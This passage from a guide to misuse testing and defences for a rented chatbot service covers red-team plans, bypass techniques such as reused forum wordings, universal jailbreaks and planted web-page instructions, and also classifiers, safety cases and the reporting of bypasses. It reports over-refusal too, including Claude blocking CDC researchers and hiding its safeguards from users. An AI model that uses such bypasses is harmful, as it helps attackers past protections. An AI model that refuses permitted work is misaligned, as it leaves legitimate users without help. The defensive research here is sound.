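Some researchers think the field has focused on the wrong attackers. *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, traces the problem to earlier work on image recognition, where attackers used optimisation to find tiny changes to a picture that fooled a model. With chatbots, people can write effective attacks by hand, and the harm depends on complicated social questions. The abstract argues that the literature still focuses disproportionately on worst-case attacks found by optimisation, with little thought about whether the bypasses matter for safety.

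The talk also criticizes researchers for mostly ignoring attackers who hold a conversation, although these are very common. It adds that many attacks reported as successful may not show a failure by the model, because developers have moved away from judgmental refusals while benchmarks still count some permitted answers as unsafe.

Both criticisms apply to parts of the evidence above. The MLCommons benchmark does not cover conversations. It handles permitted answers better than a test that counts any non-refusal as unsafe, because it grades answers on whether they give practical help or treat the harmful act as acceptable. But its standard is not any particular developer's policy, so some of the 20 per cent of plain requests for sexual content that drew "unsafe" answers may have been ones the developer meant its model to answer. A team should therefore judge test answers by its own use list.

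There is also a good case for worst-case testing. On a public chatbot, the most skilled attacker determines how much effort a bypass takes for everyone, because others can copy the wording once it is online. If a specialist fails, that is evidence that less skilled people using the same methods would fail too, whereas a novice's failure is almost no evidence that a specialist would. And attacks that need experts today may be available in a cheap tool next year, as the hacker who sells ready-made bypasses of Claude has shown.

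But worst-case tests don't replace the other tests. A specialist's success in six hours doesn't show whether the wordings the petty abuser finds on forums work, and a specialist's failure to extract weapons information is no evidence of how the chatbot responds to someone in crisis who returns to the same conversation every night. When a single success could be catastrophic, the team needs the strongest attackers it can find. When the harm comes from volume, as with fraud, or from ordinary conversations, as with self-harm, the team learns more by imitating the people who cause or suffer it.

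### A test plan for the example service

The plan below uses the three attacker profiles chosen earlier and the separate page for users at risk. The testers work from 20 prohibited requests taken from the use list. All the numbers are invented.

| Attacker | Budget | What counts as success | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty abuser | 300 wordings from public forums, unchanged, with each of the 20 requests, ten times each | A complete answer that the user could act on | One success rated high or critical, or one wording that works on five requests |
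| Hobbyist who publishes | Three skilled testers, 40 hours each; long conversations allowed | One technique that works on at least 15 of the 20 requests | One such technique, until someone blocks it and the testers can't restore it in another 40 hours |
| Organised criminal | Two testers, 80 hours each, with 50 accounts, scripts and a second language model | A finished result, such as a program that runs on an isolated computer | One finished result rated high or critical |
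| User at risk | Clinicians play 30 people, each returning over two weeks | Information about methods, or encouragement | A single case |

The test for the petty abuser uses 60,000 messages because the team needs about 58,000 attempts without a success to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through. If only 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the team can be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate is below about one in 1,000, and at that rate the same attacker would still have a 63 per cent chance. A script can send the messages, but repeating one wording ten times gives less information than trying ten different wordings, so these figures, which assume independent attempts, overstate the team's certainty.

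The figure of 40 hours for the hobbyist is a judgement. AISI needed less time than that for GPT-5.5, and the one serious finding in Anthropic's last test took 30 hours. Some operators will find the rule too strict, since the chatbots of leading developers might fail it. They can loosen it before testing begins, for instance by counting only techniques that unlock requests rated high or critical, which is better than keeping a strict rule that managers expect to ignore.

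An operator should ask the developer for test results on weapons and child sexual abuse material instead of running those tests itself, because its own testers could break the law or produce something dangerous. It should also ask who attacked the model, for how long, and what counted as a success, since "we found no universal bypass" means little without those details.

In the scripted test, a language model can judge the answers first. Two people then read every answer it marks as a success, plus 500 chosen at random from those it marks as failures. Each unsafe answer they find in that sample represents about 120 in the full set, so even one is a reason to fix the judging model and run it again. The readers shouldn't know which version of the service produced an answer, or they may be more lenient with the one they hope to release.

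The plan also needs a test that a chatbot can't pass by refusing everything. The team sends 500 harmless requests, including a nurse's question about dangerous doses and an administrator's question about patching a known flaw, and stops the release if the assistant refuses more than ten. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak, which is the kind of failure that a test made up only of attacks would miss.

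Finally, the team has to test the service as users will use it, with the real standing instructions, classifiers and search tool connected. Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software could act as bypasses, however good the classifiers were. The team should record the date, model version, standing instructions and all classifier settings for each run. When the developer replaces the model, the old results no longer describe the service, so the team reruns at least the scripted tests before switching users to the new model.

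## Choosing defences, handling reports and revising the threat model

The operator of the example service chooses which model to rent before it writes any code, and that choice is one of its most important decisions about defence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the non-profit FAR.AI, describes a test of four leading models against high-risk misuse under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Every weakness that FAR.AI found was to a known class of attack for which a defence already exists, so the difference seems to come from which defences each developer chose to install.

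### What each defence stops and what it costs

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways of restricting a model into three layers: the data it learns from, the training itself, and the system around the finished model. An operator that rents its model controls only part of the surrounding system and has to ask the developer for everything else.

| Defence | What it stops best | What it costs, and what it misses |
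|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Plain requests, from anyone | Refusals of honest questions; rewording often defeats it |
| Classifiers | Usable harmful answers, however the user disguised the request | False alarms, delay and computing; misses tasks split across accounts |
| Limits on tools | Harmful actions, whatever the model has read | Convenience; does nothing about harmful text |
| Rate limits | Scripts that try thousands of wordings | Annoys heavy users; weak if new accounts are free |
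| Account monitoring | Patterns across many sessions | Staff time and privacy; often acts after the harm |
| Verified access | Anonymous attackers who want sensitive help | Identity checks; shuts out honest people without credentials |
| Protection of the likely target | Harm after an answer has left the service | Depends on other organisations |

The Frontier Model Forum says current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying abilities intact. Developers can retrain a model against each new bypass, but if they overdo it, the model starts refusing ordinary medical questions. They can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but that protection fails if a user supplies the missing knowledge during the conversation. On the example service, this takes one file upload.

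Several kinds of classifier are available, at different costs. The simplest is a general language model prompted to classify text as harmful or harmless. An operator can set one up quickly, but has to pay to run a second model on every message. A classifier trained for the purpose takes longer to build, but it costs less to run and can stop an answer partway through. Probes, which use the main model's activations, cost the least to run, but they generally need retraining for every new version of the model, and only the model's developer can install them. The example service's team could start with the simplest kind and replace it once the computing bill justifies the work.

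Limits on tools are the most dependable defence on the list because ordinary software enforces them. Natanzi and Tang recommend source labels, lists of approved sources and least privilege against people who plant instructions in web pages. Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. For instance, the example service's server could refuse to send any search request that repeats more than eight consecutive words from an uploaded file. This would stop hidden text on a web page from making the chatbot leak a line of a user's contract word for word, though a paraphrase would still get through. It would also stop a tenant from searching for the exact wording of a clause his landlord wrote.

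The value of a rate limit depends on how hard it is to get more accounts. Suppose a bypass works once in 1,000 attempts, so that a user needs 693 attempts for an even chance of success. Under a limit of 50 messages a day (an invented figure), those attempts would take two weeks on one account, or one day on 14 accounts. If sign-up needs only a free e-mail address, 14 accounts are almost as easy to get as one, so the operator would gain more by asking new users to confirm a phone number than by lowering the limit to 40. Either limit would also interrupt someone playing a text adventure for three hours long before it hindered a criminal.

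Account monitoring needs a scale of responses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then closes the account. The developer reports a user to the authorities only if the case is serious enough and a person has reviewed it. The example service can use this sequence for everyone except users at risk.

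Protecting the target means helping whoever would be harmed by a successful bypass. The Forum's examples include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. On a smaller scale, a chatbot operator that finds users have been producing messages in a bank's name can describe the pattern to the bank, which can warn its customers and adjust its filters.

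### Verified access for sensitive uses

Anthropic offers one underlying model on two sets of terms, as Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted partners. This arrangement helped during the suspension in June, because a government can more easily approve access for a list of named users than for the general public. Anthropic reports that the government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on both models.

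The case for such an arrangement is even clearer in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only a question about those components can't determine whether it came from a pharmacologist or a poisoner. As of August 2026, Fable 5 therefore passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, and Anthropic conceded that this made it unusable for professional biology research. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Claude models with more permissive safeguards.

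Developers still have work to do after they verify a user's identity. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that they require verified users to follow good security practices, because an attacker can otherwise steal access from a careless one. Monitoring those users would help, but laboratories that handle confidential work may not accept it. The check also establishes only who somebody is, so a verified penetration tester can still attack a company that never hired her. It may also exclude competent researchers who have no employer.

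The example service should leave verification to the developer, and direct the few professionals who need it to the developer's own programme.

### The price of a safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. This safety margin catches harmful requests that look slightly less harmful than usual. It also makes small bypasses less damaging, because a user who gets just past the classifier's boundary reaches only harmless material. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

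The price depends on how rare harmful conversations are. Suppose that 10 of the example service's 1,000,000 daily conversations are seriously harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest (all invented figures). Then on an average day:

harmful conversations caught = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.

Fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations is harmful, even though the classifier correctly passes 99.9 per cent of harmless conversations. If every flag closed the user's account, the operator would ban about 1,000 honest users a day along with nine or ten attackers. Having people review each flag for three minutes would take about 50 hours a day. A flag should therefore have mild consequences at first, such as a refusal with an explanation, and anything harsher should wait for further evidence about the account.

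Suppose the team widens the margin until the classifier catches 99 per cent of harmful conversations but flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It catches 9.9 harmful conversations a day instead of 9.5, and false alarms rise from 1,000 to 10,000. That is 9,000 ÷ 0.4 = 22,500 more false alarms for each additional harmful conversation caught. This may be acceptable for blocking help with a weapon that could kill thousands but would be absurd for blocking crude jokes, so the team should set a separate margin for each harm on its failure list.

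A better classifier produces fewer false alarms at the same point on this scale. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because otherwise it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the new version diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests. A similar improvement across all subjects would cut the example service's false alarms from 1,000 a day to 150.

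Until then, refusals made Fable 5 much less useful in some subjects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testers counted refusals as failures, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent and its rank fell from second to 94th.

Anthropic sends blocked requests to a weaker model, so users blocked by mistake still get an answer. This works for biology and hacking, where the danger comes from abilities that the weaker model lacks. It would not work for fraud or self-harm, because even a small, old model can write a convincing bank message or tell a desperate person that suicide is reasonable.

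Users also need to know when a safeguard has intervened. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguards on the development of advanced language models, but later made them visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, but an honest user who receives a poor answer can't tell that a classifier caused it and so can't report the mistake.

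### When layers fail together

No single defence is good enough, so developers combine several, which security specialists call defence in depth. The layers help less if they fail on the same attacks.

Suppose the model answers 10 per cent of the harmful requests it should refuse, and the output classifier misses 5 per cent of harmful answers. If these failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

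0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

With 10 harmful conversations a day, one would succeed every 20 days. But if every attack that defeats the classifier also defeats the model, the share that succeeds is 5 per cent, or one every two days. If each layer is strong where the other is weak, the share could be below 0.5 per cent. The team can't tell from the multiplication alone which case describes its service.

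Attackers look for whatever defeats both layers, so the true rate at which attacks get through tends to be higher than the product of the two layers' failure rates. For example, a request in a language that is rare in training data may get past the model and the classifier for the same reason. Natanzi and Tang conclude that separate defences for separate problems rarely combine well.

A team can measure the overlap in the layers' failures by recording each layer's verdict on every test attack, including attacks that another layer has already stopped. Suppose that of 2,000 attacks, the model complies with 200 and the classifier fails to recognise 100 as harmful. If the layers failed independently, about 10 attacks would get past both. If the testers count 60, the layers fail together six times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Another reason to test the whole system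 as well as its parts, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that components that each work correctly can create a new weakness when combined.

Each extra layer can also add false alarms. Two classifiers that each wrongly block 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations will together block up to 0.2 per cent, or 2,000 a day out of a million. The operator therefore gains more from a layer that examines something different, such as the account's history or the tool's permissions, than from a second classifier that reads the same text.

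### Whether defences belong in the model

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers put far too much of their effort into the model.

They argue that whether a text is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing e-mail may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A developer who wanted the model to refuse every phishing e-mail would have to make it refuse to write e-mails. Likewise, most questions from someone developing a biological weapon would concern ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself.

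They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, this means e-mail scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which companies have been improving for decades. They also think testers should stop asking whether someone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes, and instead give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

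This objection applies even without bypasses. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers may be able to fix bypasses, but point out that much misuse doesn't require them, as with the Russian buyer whose requests all looked mundane. The objection applies equally to classifiers, because they read the same conversation as the model and lack the same facts. It applies less to account monitoring, because a reviewer can consider hundreds of messages together and sometimes compare them with an attack that has already happened.

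They make exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They at first included intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether someone consented. They still think that refusing all intimate images is worthwhile, since the public loses little. That correction weakens the general principle. A model lacks the facts to separate consensual images from the rest, or marketing from phishing, yet a safeguard in the model makes sense for the images and not for the marketing. Whether it makes sense depends on how much people lose when the model refuses everyone.

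Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The reply is most convincing where nobody downstream can help. There is no scanner between the example service and a person in a suicidal crisis who is reading its answer, and no filter would have protected the woman whose former colleague waited outside her office.

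Narayanan and Kapoor admit that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, everyone has to learn to distrust photographs because anyone can now generate a realistic one.

One of their premises has also become less certain since 2024, when they could say that information about creating pathogens was readily available on the internet and that the hard parts were practical. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". That is a developer's judgement of its own product, and the randomised trial with 2025 models found no clear benefit for novices. But if Anthropic is right about more skilled attackers, only the developer can withhold the help.

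For each entry on the failure list, the team should ask who else could prevent the harm and whether they are likely to. The example service shares the job of stopping fraud with banks and e-mail companies, which catch many fraudulent messages. Antivirus companies catch some malware. For self-harm and the tracking of private people, the operator and the developer are the last who can intervene, so their training and classifiers for these harms deserve the most work.

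### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Some attacks will still succeed, so the team has to justify releasing the service. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step.

The UK AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The requirement should specify what the safeguards must do, rather than what users may do. For example, developers can test whether they meet the requirement that "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks", whereas a policy can include "users may not carry out cyberattacks" without anyone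 enforcing it. The Institute also advises developers to specify what kinds of attackers they have in mind, and to let third parties gather or check some of the evidence.

Clymer and colleagues work out a full example for a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the expected harm stays below a threshold *T*. To support it, a red team (people paid to attack the safeguards) tries to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time each success takes. A formula then converts that time into risk:

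R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from one success, *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The capability gain, or uplift, is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

Safeguards enter through *p(t)*. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r/Q* days with an unrestricted model. Evading the safeguards takes an additional *E(r)* days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

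p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q).

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are ten attempts a year, and half of the attackers give up after 30 days and the other half after 100. Each day of work adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success without an assistant and 0.2 points with an unrestricted one. With safeguards, each day of useful work requires two more days spent evading the safeguards.

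| Situation | Success within 30 days | Success within 100 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1.5% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Unrestricted assistant | 6% | 20% | 1.30 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 6.7% | 0.43 |

The unrestricted assistant adds about one success a year, and the safeguarded one adds about one every nine years. If the safeguards made the work take four times as long instead of three, the attacker could work just as fast without the assistant, so it would add nothing. Limited safeguards can therefore be enough if the attacker's alternatives are slow.

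The estimate is valid only while the safeguards keep working. The imagined developer therefore keeps its red team searching for bypasses after release, retrains its models every 24 hours on the new ones found, and buys bypasses on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice to afford. It also promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated all the safeguards suddenly failing and found that, with their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers needed time to finish their projects.

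A month would be far too long for harms that take an afternoon, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. The example service could use this method for weapons but not for fraud, where a criminal can send thousands of messages within hours of learning a new wording. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, which leaves out the rocket builders in Yemen. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They recommend erring on the side of caution but warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf". GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* also notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

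Even a rough safety case is useful, because a sceptic can see exactly where they disagree with it. The one for the example service could fit on one page. The team might claim that someone who pastes 1,000 known wordings from forums has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting a seriously harmful answer. The evidence would be the scripted test of 60,000 messages. The team would also list its assumptions, including that the attempts are independent, that the developer has not changed the model, and that the operator blocks newly published wordings within a day. A reader who doubts the last assumption can ask how long the operator took to block the previous three wordings.

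### Receiving reports from outside

Outsiders find many bypasses before the developer does, and what they do with them depends on who will take their reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who look for bypasses themselves, described the main developers' reporting programmes in August 2026. The programmes' terms change often, so anyone with a bypass to report should read the current ones.

| Programme | What it accepts | Conditions or exclusions |
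|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, weapons bounties | Bypasses that yield chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons information | Accepted applicants only; a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber channel | Cyber bypasses of Fable 5, from anyone | No payment; the finder agrees on the date of publication with Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Conventional flaws, such as access to other users' accounts | Exclude bypasses, where a programme exists at all |

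*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. Google sends reports of prohibited content, which is what a refusal bypass usually produces, to separate channels. It says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers users to report them through the feedback buttons in its products. This is partly true, because developers cannot repair a trained refusal as neatly as a faulty line of code. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's buttons and forms, and found nowhere to describe a bypass method rather than a single bad answer.

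Reporting by e-mail can be worse. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal bypass, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Non-disclosure agreements cause the sharpest dispute. Developers have a good reason for secrecy while a bypass still works. But Anthropic's weapons-related programme forbids participants to disclose bypasses, "even resolved ones", without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts and findings. A participant may not be free to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements should permanently cover the full prompts and harmful answers, which remain dangerous, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period, and inform governments and other affected developers.

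A researcher who finds a bypass that works on several models has to fill in several forms to report it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They built FLARE-AI, a free tool that asks at least six questions and produces one standard report for several recipients. Possible recipients include the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated fixes among software companies since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a recipient of the report can fix the flaw or coordinate the work of the affected companies.

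Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as feeding reports directly into CERT/CC's process. But at the launch on 1 July, its makers called it a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Until that changes, a researcher should download the finished report and also send it to the developer and CERT/CC directly.

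The example service needs its own form, because neither the developer nor CERT/CC will know about the service's standing instructions. The form should first ask whether the report involves sexual material about children. If so, it should direct the reporter to the authorities and accept no files, as FLARE-AI does. Otherwise, it should ask for the wording, the date, how many times the reporter tried it and how many times it worked. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends including such frequencies because they help the recipient decide what to handle first.

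The operator should also promise not to close the accounts of people who report in good faith, and should set its deadlines for handling reports in advance. For instance, it might have someone reproduce a possible high or critical finding within four hours and a low one within a week. Findings about the model's training go to the developer the same day. Anthropic has said it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A small operator can't match that, but it can make sure an urgent report alerts someone at any hour.

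### Events that reopen the threat model

Reports are one reason to revise the seven documents. Other reasons come from the operator, its developer or its competitors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists new forms of access, such as letting customers retrain a model, as a reason to test again. It also includes outside developments, such as new software for building AI agents and new ways around safeguards.

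| Event | What may have changed | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies a more capable model | What a bypass would let someone do | Reruns the scripted tests and rates old findings again, including broad ones that were harmless before |
| The operator adds a tool, such as e-mail | The harms and the people affected | Redraws the diagram, extends the failure list and sets permissions before launch |
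| Someone publishes a working technique | The skill an attacker needs | Searches the logs for it, blocks it and tests variations |
| A free model offers the same help without safeguards | The capability gain from a bypass | Lowers the relevant ratings and considers a narrower safety margin |
| The developer changes a classifier | Both missed attacks and false alarms | Repeats the tests with harmful and harmless requests |

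The release of a free model with the same abilities is the only event in the table that is a reason to relax a safeguard. It applies only to harms where availability elsewhere matters, which excludes self-harm.

A developer can restrict a model in ways its customers don't see, as it did with Fable 5's hidden safeguards, and an operator could mistake the result for a fault in its own software. The contract should require the developer to give notice of any change to the model or its classifiers. The operator can also run a script that sends the same 200 requests every night, half of them prohibited and half harmless, and alerts someone when the number of refusals in either half changes.
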